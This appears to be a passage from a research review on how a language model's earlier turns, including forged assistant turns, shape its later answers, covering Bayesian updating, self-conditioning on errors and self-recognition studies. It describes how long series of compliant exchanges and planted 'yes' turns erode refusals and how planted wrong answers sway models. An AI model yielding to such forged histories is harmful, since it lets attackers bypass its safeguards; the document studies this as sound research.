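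In 2024, several groups reported that a long series of example exchanges could bring back behaviour that training had suppressed, which the formula can explain. Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version and concluded that chat training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but not the rate at which examples raised it again. In the worked example, this would mean lowering b without changing γ. Lowering b from −3 to −5 would move the crossover from 2.25 compliant turns to 6.25 but would not remove it. To make refusals independent of past answers, training would have to reduce γ as well.

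### Checking whether the updating is coherent

Bayesian updating has a property, called the martingale property, that can be checked without knowing what the hidden variable is. A model's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it could hold after its next answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If answering would make the model more willing on average, it should already be more willing.

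In the worked example, the model complies 5% of the time at first and 27% of the time after one yes. For the average to stay at 5%, it has to comply about 4% of the time after one no. So a yes raises compliance by 22 points, while a no lowers it by only about one because a no was already expected.

This could explain why earlier refusals had a larger effect than earlier acceptances in the cybersecurity experiment by Yang and colleagues. Their models usually complied when asked directly, so a refusal was the surprising answer. Weighting the compliance rates after acceptances and after refusals by how often the models did or didn't comply with direct requests gives an average of 75.2%, almost exactly the direct rate (calculated here from the published counts).

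The match is probably partly luck. The same calculation gives 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose direct rate is 94%, and 75% for MiniMax M2.5, whose direct rate is 66%, so the errors partly cancel across models. The calculation also counts every answer short of full compliance as a refusal, although most of these answers were bounded assistance. The histories also contained two forged answers, but the martingale property concerns answers generated by the model itself.

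In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 continue simple series of random data, and tested whether the models' predictions changed on average as their own output accumulated. In some settings the predictions did change, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination" because the model had received no new information.

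Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test under conditions closer to normal use. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The average answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most experiments on precedent use only one or two earlier answers, so they fall within the period of drift.

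Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of past answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty, because its answers agree when it is confident and vary when it is not. This is very close to the idea that a model reads its earlier turns as evidence about itself, but they offer their explanation as an intuition and do not test it against alternatives.

According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), models' predictions can also change when the same examples are in a different order, which should make no difference to an exact Bayesian learner. Overall, the predictions can still be close to Bayesian ones. We can therefore reasonably treat the log-odds formula as a useful approximation, though it may be least reliable in short conversations.

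### An action is not an observation

Even a model that updated perfectly could be making a mistake, because the formula treats assistant turns as data from outside the model. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) argues that a model should not treat turns it wrote itself this way.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't mention what the expert knew. When the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then applies the rule it learned from the expert, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it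 picked, although the true probability is still one half.

The difference is between conditioning on an action and intervening. With c for the hidden fact and a for the action, the two cases are

p(c | a) ∝ p(a | c) p(c)

p(c | do(a)) = p(c)

The first line applies when someone who knew c chose the action, so the choice is evidence about c. In the second line, "do" marks an action chosen without knowledge of c, so the factor p(a | c) drops out and the belief about c does not change.

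Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In one run, an imitator that treated its own pulls as evidence chose lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, even though it won only five times and lever 1 was the best. In another run, it settled on lever 2. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions was choosing lever 1 almost every time by the last five rounds in all three of its runs.

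The first imitator gets stuck because it learns more from having chosen a lever than from the bad result. An expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 when it is the best lever as when lever 1 is. A loss on lever 3 is only three times as likely when lever 3 is not the best. So when the imitator pulls lever 3 and loses, it still doubles the odds that lever 3, rather than lever 1, is the best (calculated here from the stated probabilities).

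For a chat model, the user's messages are observations and its own replies are actions. A model trained only to predict text isn't trained to treat them differently. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The transcript now reads as if someone who knew the answer had written that name, so the model continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper. Treating its own output as evidence in this way could also lead a model to repeat other mistakes.

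With refusals, the hidden fact might be whether the colleague is in on the April Fools' joke. A human assistant who wrote the out-of-office reply may have known the colleague would find it funny, but the model wrote it without knowing. If the model then takes its own agreement as a sign that the colleague won't mind, it makes the same mistake as the imitator with the boxes.

In the worked example, a model that treated its compliant turns as interventions would drop the term 2√N. Its log-odds would stay at −3 and its refusal would be history-independent, so it would comply 5% of the time after nine compliant turns, just as it did after none. The model could still learn from the user's responses, which are observations. If the user reports that the colleague laughed at the out-of-office reply, the letter becomes more acceptable.

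Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when the observations already reveal the hidden fact. Earlier answers should therefore matter most when the request is ambiguous. Self-perception theory predicts the same pattern for a different reason, so finding it would not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Can a model learn about itself from its own choices?

The argument works best when c is a fact about the world that had no influence on the model's answer. A model's own policy is different because it produced the answer. If a model is unsure of its policy, it would be a mistake to ignore a yes it has just given, since that yes is a sample from the policy. Ortega and colleagues' analysis allows for this, because they stress that the right update depends on what causes what.

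Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop this reply into a formal theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their idealised agents predict both their surroundings and their own actions, and revise their beliefs about both as they go. For instance, an agent that chooses to cooperate gains evidence that an exact copy of itself will cooperate too. These agents are guaranteed to predict accurately in the long run only if one of their initial hypotheses correctly describes the world, including the agents themselves.

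A chat model may not meet that condition, because what it has learned about how one answer predicts the next comes largely from text by other people. Douglas and colleagues show how this can mislead a model, using a card game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, a game that opens with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random and then imitates the ones who won. It opens with hearts two times out of three, because random players who open with diamonds usually fail to follow through, although the model itself would have done so. It treated its first move as evidence about what kind of player was playing, but the kinds of player it had learned about did not include itself. Training the model further on its own games corrects this.

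The reply also fails for forged turns. An experimenter's decision to write a yes has nothing to do with the model's policy, so the yes is no evidence about it. But the model usually can't be sure who wrote a turn, so some updating may be reasonable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a willing model says yes 95% of the time and an unwilling one 5%. A genuine yes then multiplies the odds of willingness by 19. If there is an even chance that the turn was planted by someone who writes yes half the time, the factor falls to about 2.6. A model that responds as strongly to forged turns as to its own is not accounting for the possibility of forgery.

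Even a genuine yes may deserve little weight. A policy gives each answer a probability, so one yes shows only that a yes was possible. Suppose a model complies with a borderline request 30% of the time and knows this about as well as if it had seen itself comply in three of ten past answers. One more yes should raise its estimate to 4 in 11, or 36%. In the worked example, a single yes raises compliance from 5% to 27%. By the same reasoning, that increase would be justified only if the model knew its own policy about as well as if it had seen just three past answers.

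When a model treats one answer as stronger evidence than it is, the effect of a chance first reply persists. In the worked example, the model would comply with the first request in one of every twenty conversations, and would then be more than five times as likely to comply with the next. The weights are the same in all twenty conversations, and resampling that first reply would probably have produced a refusal.

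### What changes when someone else wrote the examples

The account's flexibility is partly a weakness. If c is "this assistant helps with such things", refusing a larger request should make a model less likely to grant a smaller one. But Claude Opus 5 became more likely to grant the smaller request in the door-in-the-face experiment. The account can accommodate this result if c is instead "this assistant objects to claims of certainty", but it then includes the scope explanation and predicts very little unless someone specifies in advance which concept the model is inferring.

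The in-context learning account makes a more definite prediction about authorship. Because c describes the assistant in the transcript, the same words in the same position should have about the same effect whether the model, an experimenter or another model wrote them. Position can still matter, because in a play or an interview, a speaker's earlier lines predict that speaker's next line better than someone else's lines do, and a model that predicts text would learn this.

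The in-context learning account has more trouble explaining differences that depend only on who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat-trained models, unlike base models, continue their own text with more confidence than other models' text in the same assistant position. That result is about confidence in the next word, not willingness to help. If a model also complied more after its own yes than after an equally clear yes from another model, with the role and request unchanged, inference about the transcript would no longer be enough to explain its behavior.

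## Do models repeat their own mistakes for the same reason?

A borderline request has no agreed correct answer, so it is hard to say whether a model was wrong to follow its earlier reply. Mistakes are clear in arithmetic, so researchers have planted them in a model's past answers and counted how many new ones it made. They found self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to continue the pattern of its own earlier outputs, including their errors. If self-conditioning and the precedent gap have the same cause, we can also learn something about refusals from these experiments.

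Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* that a code-completion model was 8 to 215 times as likely to make certain types of error when the file already contained an error of the same type.

### A hundred additions

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user sent one word, and the model added its value to a running total and reported the total. If the user sent "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies were 88 and then 57. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. In the main experiments the model had to reply with only the total, without writing out any steps.

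Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the study got the first total right. They were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers. But Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

A small, constant error rate would also spoil a long run eventually. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, its chance of t correct turns in a row is p^t, which falls to one half at

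t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model is 99% accurate on every turn, its chance of having made no mistakes falls to 50% after about 69 turns. For that to happen by turn 15, accuracy would have to be about 95.5% (calculated here). Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy was constant by scoring each turn on whether the new total followed from the previous one, so an early mistake did not make every later answer count as wrong. The models still became less accurate as the conversation went on.

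Accuracy could fall during a conversation because of the conversation's length or because of the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues fabricated the model's past answers and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100, where every history was about equally long. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

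Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history contained no errors, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes, and that larger models are better at finding the likeliest continuation. They describe the result as a drift toward "a personality that makes errors", which is close to the hidden variable in the Bayesian account.

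Self-conditioning is different from carrying a wrong number forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records with thinking turned off, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past lines. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly from the wrong number, so its count was still 10 too high at least 16 steps later. When each later message stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. In the running-sum task, by contrast, past errors caused new mistakes in addition. A refusal could change in either way, since the model might stick to one earlier decision or become more permissive in general.

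### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, so the models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the past answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why thinking models may be less influenced by their earlier mistakes. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right and may weaken the habit of continuing the context. The software also removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model may approach each new turn more independently. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

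Gemma3 models still did worse as the share of errors in their history rose, even when they reasoned step by step in their visible replies. However, these models stopped reasoning if their past replies contained no reasoning, so the researchers had to leave forged reasoning in the history. The Gemma3 models therefore differed from the thinking models in both their training and their histories, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

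Telling the Gemma3 models to re-check their total at each turn helped at first, but the checks soon filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B, though this shortens the context as well as removing errors.

### A wrong draft of the same problem

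A later study, *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that reasoning models are vulnerable after all. It tested 11 models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model first solved the problems with nothing else in its context, then received the same problems with one or two wrong solutions and an instruction to check each one before writing its own.

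One wrong draft typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, Qwen3-32B fell from 65.0% to 41.3% and GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 17.5%. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in the study's strongest models, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini Pro. A single wrong draft never lowered their accuracy by more than about 6 points, though they were tested only on mathematics.

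Cheng and colleagues also examined how the new mistakes resembled the old ones. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution forms a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the edits needed to turn one into another. Models that had seen a wrong draft produced solutions closer to it than models that started fresh did. This remained true when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas from the draft.

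Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not reliably help. On the ten contest problems, Qwen3-32B recovered only to 48.8%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.3% without a draft, 43.8% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 25.0% when the prompt said the draft was wrong. On multiple-choice general knowledge, however, five of six models did better with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft, presumably because the label ruled out one option.

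Models that found the error themselves did not always recover from it either. Among replies that correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the two Nemotron models beat their unaided scores on all four mathematics sets, but GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% on the ten contest problems, far below its unaided 51.9%. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error raised its score with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, but the model then made less use of correct drafts.

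The drafts appeared in the user's message and came from a few of the stronger open models, so a model sometimes saw its own work and sometimes another model's. Contextual drag is therefore poor evidence that models learn about themselves from their errors. It shows that a wrong solution can mislead a model even when it doesn't appear as the model's own earlier turn.

### Errors from the assistant and errors from the user

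Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared the two sources directly. In one version of the test, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, forged assistant turns already contain the wrong answer, and the user repeats the question without comment. For controversial claims, where no answer is wrong, they planted the side that the model usually rejected. The table gives averages for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

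| Test | Planted answer from the assistant | Planted answer from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Accuracy fell by 36% | Accuracy fell by 45% |
| Spatial reasoning | Accuracy fell by 37% | Accuracy fell by 39% |
| Controversial claims | 28% of answers changed sides | 18% of answers changed sides |

In coding, one suggestion from the user did more damage than five identical mistakes by the assistant. If models gave their own past answers special weight as evidence, the assistant's mistakes should have done more. The controversial claims are closer to refusals because the model has to take a position, and there the assistant's earlier turns did have more influence. This partly fits self-perception theory, but the theory also predicts little effect where a model already has a firm view. Without a planted answer, fewer than 5% of replies departed from the model's usual side, which suggests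 its views were firm. But the researchers sampled these replies at a low temperature, which makes a model's views look firmer than they are.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a different asymmetry, in which models often failed to correct an error in their own output that they could correct when it came from outside. This "blind spot" was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models made some of the missing corrections when forced to write a word such as "However", so they were able to make them. Models may habitually continue their own text and evaluate other people's, which would not require any view about their own competence.

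Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, one wrong assistant turn lowered the accuracy of three small open models by 10% to 42%, and five such turns lowered it by 24% to 62%. After ten repetitions of a planted wrong answer on a set of difficult four-option science questions, 75% to 99% of wrong choices matched it, depending on the model. Random picks among the wrong options would match it about a third of the time. These models were copying a particular answer, whereas the running sum required a new total each turn.

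Thinking did not prevent this kind of repetition on open-ended questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a thinking budget, gave about 49 differently worded answers in 50 attempts at a typical question from one collection. When its history contained one of its own answers five times, it gave about eight. Repeating a good answer isn't a mistake, but the result shows a reasoning model can follow its past turns closely when no single answer is right.

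### Do the studies disagree about reasoning?

Sinha and colleagues found that thinking removes the influence of past errors, but Cheng and colleagues found that it does not. Both tested Qwen3 models with thinking on, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. The experiments did differ in what the error was about and where it appeared.

| Study | What the planted error answered | Where it appeared | Effect on reasoning models |
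|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Earlier steps of the task | Assistant turns | None in Qwen3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same problem | A draft in the user's message | Usually a clear drop, small in the strongest models |
| Nam and colleagues | The same question | Assistant turns or the user's message | Not measured separately for errors |

In the running sum, the earlier mistakes contain no reasoning about the next addition, which a thinking model can work out. A wrong draft of a contest solution suggests a plausible way to reach an answer the model hasn't found yet, and the prompt includes an instruction to check the draft. That instruction is not the main cause of the drop, because most of the drop remained when Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction. The contest problems are also much harder than a single addition, which may be so easy with thinking on that past errors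 have little effect.

The two results are therefore compatible. Reasoning seems to protect a model from a general record of mistakes, at least on easy steps, but not from a specific wrong answer to a hard problem. One could test whether difficulty or subject matters more by putting wrong solutions to other contest problems in the assistant's turns and then asking the model to solve a new contest problem.

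### From wrong answers to refusals

Some of these findings should also apply to what models are willing to do. The running-sum experiment shows that the content of past assistant turns can affect the next answer even when length is constant, and that a larger model isn't necessarily less affected. A reasoning model might judge each request afresh, as the Qwen3 models seem to have done with each addition. But thinking doesn't always prevent this effect, since the three reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested still complied far more often after answering an easier question.

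However, a model doesn't choose to make an arithmetic mistake. The correct total doesn't depend on how many mistakes came before, so a model that keeps making them is failing at the task. Its past errors could at most be evidence of what it is able to do, not of what it is willing to do. A borderline request, by contrast, often has more than one reasonable answer, and a model that has just written one harmless prank has some reason to treat a similar request the same way.

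Developers also train models to refuse, but they don't train them to make arithmetic mistakes. This could make refusals harder to change than arithmetic answers. Or it could make them easier to change in long conversations, if the training mainly used single requests.

One arithmetic study, Şenol (2026), *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, includes something like a refusal. The user reveals a word problem piece by piece, and each reply has to give an answer or state that the model needs more information. Şenol compared conversations that kept the model's own replies with versions that contained only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 68.8% of the problems with its replies and 89.6% without them, and Mistral-7B solved 6.3% with its replies and 35.4% without them. Llama-4 Scout also solved more problems without its replies, but the difference was not significant.

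When Mistral-7B could see its past replies, it tended to keep asking for more information after it had everything it needed. If the model had applied only the stated reason for not answering, as the scope explanation suggests, it should have answered once that reason no longer held. The behaviour fits better with the model continuing the pattern of its earlier replies. Şenol warns that removing the replies also shortens the context, and Mistral-7B is a small, old model. However, the model had written the earlier turns itself.

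The same problem appears in less artificial settings. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors and habits of style that carry over from a model's past replies into later ones in real conversations. Sinha and colleagues read records of failures by agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) on three benchmarks, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. Those judgments were subjective, and we can't tell from the records whether the agents would have succeeded with a clean history.

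### The matching experiment on refusals

A refusal version of the running-sum experiment would need a long series of different requests, all harmless but near the limit of what the model will do. The user's messages would be the same in every conversation. The experimenter would forge the replies so that the assistant accepts 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the requests, with acceptances and refusals of similar length. The final request would be on a new subject, so that no earlier answer contained anything useful to copy.

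Refusals have no obvious equivalent of the error-free history, because no set of decisions is simply correct. The closest substitute is the decisions the model makes when the user makes each request directly. A history built from those decisions would show the effect of length while keeping the model's usual behaviour.

Existing experiments cover only the ends of this range, because the forged histories used by Yang and colleagues and by Bigelow and colleagues each pointed in one direction throughout. A series that mixes yeses and refusals would show whether each additional yes makes the model more likely to comply. Because every request in the series is new, the user would not seem to be repeating one the model had already refused.

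If earlier turns don't affect refusals, the model will comply with the final request equally often whatever share of the earlier requests it accepted. If compliance rises with that share when thinking is off but stays level when thinking is on, the running-sum result applies to refusals too. If compliance rises in both cases, reasoning about the request is not enough to remove the effect of earlier turns.

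## Do models treat their own turns differently from other text?

Most of the results so far could have come from a model that continues any text the same way, whoever wrote it. To use an earlier reply as evidence of its own policy, a model must at least distinguish that reply from other people's text, and this distinction must affect what it does next.

An earlier reply can be the model's own because it appears in an assistant turn, because the model generated it, or because the user describes it as the model's. In an ordinary conversation, the model generated the text in its assistant turns. Someone else wrote the text in a forged turn, and an argument that a user introduces as "your earlier reasoning" may be neither in an assistant turn nor written by the model. Researchers have varied position, authorship and label separately, with rather different results.

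### One text in three kinds of message

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model processes the same text differently depending on whose message it appears in. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions that contain no instructions and no "I" or "you". Using the model's own chat template, they placed each description in an assistant, user or system message and followed it with a question from the user. The wording is the same in all three versions, so any difference in how the model processes the description comes from the role marker and its associated formatting. Authorship plays no part, because the models had not written the descriptions.

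As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues measured how far apart the three versions of a description were at each layer. With D for distance and A, U and S for the assistant, user and system versions, they calculated

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each of them. R_A is then 0.25, a low value because the assistant version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other. The same calculation for the user version gives 1.6. A layer passes the test if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the descriptions set aside for testing. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of the network passes.

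Thirteen of the 25 open models had a self-index, which Li and colleagues compare to the signal that lets a singing cricket suppress its response to its own chirps. In Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 layers passed. The difference between the assistant and user versions was as large near the end of a description as near its beginning, while the difference between the user and system versions had halved.

The researchers also asked each model whether the AI, the user or the system had written the description. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" (the AI) at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with 77% probability for assistant messages and at most 7% for the others. The last column of the table shows how much a model's next-token predictions within the description differed between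 the assistant version and the other two, relative to how much they differed between the user and system versions.

| Group | Models | Relative change in predictions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No self-index, no recognition | 12 | 0.46 |
| Self-index, no recognition | 6 | 1.3 |
| Self-index and recognition | 7 | 5.1 |

All seven models that recognised their own messages were among the 13 with a self-index. If recognition and having a self-index were unrelated, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, although several share a developer and probably much of their training.

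In the seven recognising models, moving the description from a user message to an assistant message changed predictions much more than an ordinary change in wording did. Changing one word in an introductory sentence, such as "hospital" to "school", had only 8% as much effect as the move. In the models with neither an index nor recognition, it had 81% as much.

In this test the description opened the conversation, which assistant messages rarely do. Li and colleagues also placed the description after a user's request, where a precedent would normally appear. Five of 17 models recognised it there, and all five had an index, as did the models that recognised it in the first arrangement. Gemma-4-31B had an index only in the second arrangement, so whether a model has one can depend on how the conversation is arranged.

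### Removing the mark and adding it

A difference inside a model may not affect its behaviour, so Li and colleagues edited the self-index in six of the recognising models, testing one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a description differed most. They then replaced an assistant message's values along those directions with the values for the same text as a user message, leaving everything else unchanged.

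After this edit, the models said they had written the message at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit, which gave a user message the assistant values, made every model more likely to say it had written that message. This increase ranged from 9% to more than 100% of the normal difference between assistant and user messages. The models could still report the last number in the description and multiply two-digit numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

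The researchers also devised a number-guessing game in which the model is never asked who wrote a message. Under the rules, one player, the setter, thinks of a number and should reply only "Go ahead" until the other player guesses. The writer of a later message then says they are the setter. If that message is in an assistant turn, the model is the setter and should say "Go ahead", but if it is in a user turn, the model should guess a number. Two of the edited models could not play because they behaved the same way in both cases. The others played in nine combinations of model, mode and prompt. In all nine, at least one of the two edits changed the model's role as predicted, and neither ever changed it in the opposite direction.

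This is fairly close to what self-perception would require, since a statement affects the model's later behaviour differently when it appears in the model's own turn than when it appears in a user's. But under the game's rules it matters who wrote a statement, so a model that follows them has to take that into account. An ordinary conversation contains no indication that a model's earlier yes should count for more than someone else's.

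The mark also depends on formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block in past assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left the block out and kept reasoning off, only nine early layers passed the test, and the probability that the model claimed an assistant message as its own fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning on, the model still claimed 63% of them. Li and colleagues reply that adding the index to a user message, which has no such block, is enough to make a model claim it. That shows what the mark does once it is present, but in this model its presence depends largely on a small piece of formatting. How a developer formats old replies could therefore affect whether a model treats them as its own.

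Two earlier models with the same architecture, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, have no self-index, so the difference presumably comes from training. Li and colleagues suspect training as an agent, in which a model has to distinguish its own actions from the results its tools return, but they did not test this. If models without a self-index have precedent gaps of the usual size, the index cannot be causing those gaps. The published experiments on refusal do not compare the gaps in models with and without an index.

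### Less uncertainty about its own writing

The transcript doesn't record who generated an assistant turn, but the text itself may give it away. G. and Lindsey looked for signs of this in a model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible next tokens

Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model processed all five sets of answers in the assistant's position. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it splits its probability evenly between two tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Unusually predictable prose from one model would not explain this, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

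Llama-3.1-70B was also more certain about its own answers when they appeared in a user turn or without chat formatting, but the difference was largest when they appeared in an assistant turn. Position and authorship therefore both mattered. The effect of authorship was absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released versions from several points in its training, showed no advantage for its own text before chat training. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only in assistant turns. After direct preference optimization, it also appeared in user turns and unformatted text, and reinforcement learning then widened it. It is surprising that the advantage appeared after the first two methods, since neither requires a model to learn from its own output, and G. and Lindsey can't fully explain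 it.

A model can show this effect without having a concept of itself. It samples its answers from its own predictions, so few of the tokens are surprising when it processes them again. G. and Lindsey found a representation of how surprising the latest token was, and changing that representation changed the entropy of the next prediction. A model's own "yes" might therefore influence it more than another model's "yes" simply because the wording is more familiar.

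Llama-3.1-70B could also report that someone had planted the start of its answer, through a different mechanism. In one example, the user asked it to think of a food, and the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is". The model usually reported the interference. The researchers then replaced its internal record of the user's question with that of a question specifically about haggis. For four of the five topics they tested this way, the estimated chance of a report fell below 1%. The model seems to have compared the answer with what it would have said to the recorded question. The representation of surprise played no part in this comparison. The same check could help the model detect a forged earlier turn, particularly one in which it appears to agree to something it would ordinarily refuse.

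A model may recognise a characteristic voice more than a record of what it wrote. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B write one-sentence summaries in various personas, then asked the model in its normal assistant role whether it had written them. It claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries but 5% of the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. It also claimed summaries by its own base model about as confidently as its own. When the model answered in a distinctive persona such as the pirate, the best predictor of its answers was how much more familiar a text was to that persona than to the ordinary assistant. The assistant thus seems to be the standard of comparison, at least in this model.

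Text by a different model can still influence the reply when it appears in the assistant's position. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model that took over another model's conversation drifted towards the other model's style. The drift was smaller when the history had been rewritten in the new model's own style. When the rewriting imitated a third model, the replies moved towards that model's style instead.

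### An invented answer in the model's turn

If a model treats its own turns as evidence about itself, it should give less weight to a turn it recognises as someone else's. Wang and colleagues collected relevant data using harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose independent or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then wrote an assistant turn that argued for the other option and had the user ask for one final answer. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any earlier assistant text had been inserted.

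Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in 28% of these conversations while still saying that it had written the invented turn. In 4%, it identified the turn as foreign but followed it. The published detection rates imply that in about another 5%, it identified the turn as foreign and returned to its usual answer. It therefore returned to its usual answer in about a third of the conversations and followed the invented turn in the rest (calculated here). This is a large effect for a single invented turn, because these preferences had survived seven rewordings.

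Detecting planted text was only weakly related to resisting it. Across eight models, three ways of planting text and both directions of the planted preference, the correlation between detection accuracy and the rate of resistance was 0.08. This correlation compares overall rates, so it gives little evidence about what happens within one conversation. The rounded figures for Opus 4.5 suggest that it returned to its usual answer in roughly half the conversations in which it identified the invented turn and in about three in ten of the others. This could mean that the model gives somewhat less weight to turns it didn't write, but it identified so few of them that the difference could also be chance.

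Whether the planted position matched the model's usual choice had a much clearer effect. Wang and colleagues also planted text that argued for the usual choice. The odds that a model would move away from the planted position were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when that position conflicted with its usual choice as when the two matched. Most of the resistance therefore seems to come from the model's existing preference. A model that would give the same answer anyway can return to it without identifying who wrote the planted turn.

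Wang and colleagues measured detection conservatively, with reasoning turned off and a forced choice between "me" and "not me". Opus 4.5 never labelled its own text "not me", and with stronger prompting it identified far more of the text planted in its reasoning. A model that misses a forged precedent in this test may still recognise it under other conditions.

Opus 4.5 sometimes followed answers that it had identified as not its own. So for refusals, even a large precedent gap after a forged yes does not show that the model took the yes as its own.

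### Calling an argument the model's own

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) varied only whether an argument was labelled as the model's own. The researchers told seven models to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong answer and asked again. In half the trials they gave no source for the argument, and in the other half they added a note that the model had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question.

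The note made every model more likely to abandon its correct answer. The average rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7%, an increase of 7.1 points before rounding.

| Model | No source given | Labelled as the model's own | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
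| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer almost every time even without the note, so the note could not increase the rate much. Gemma-4-26B could have changed its answer much more often, but the note had little effect. Within the Qwen family, the effect shrank as the models grew, although G. and Lindsey found that larger models were better at recognising their own text. A model's sensitivity to the label is therefore probably separate from its ability to recognise its own writing.

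When models were not told who wrote an argument, whether they had written it themselves made no consistent difference. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared each model's own arguments with those of the other six, using the longest arguments in their study. Models changed their answers 50.2% of the time after their own arguments and 48.6% of the time after the others'. The models either did not recognise their own arguments or were not swayed by having written them.

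The experiment has no version in which the note attributes the argument to someone else. Any statement of where an argument came from might make it more persuasive. The note's wording, "you produced this when asked the same question", also implies that the argument was sincere, though the model had been instructed to write it. Self-perception theory would predict a weaker effect if the model had known about the instruction.

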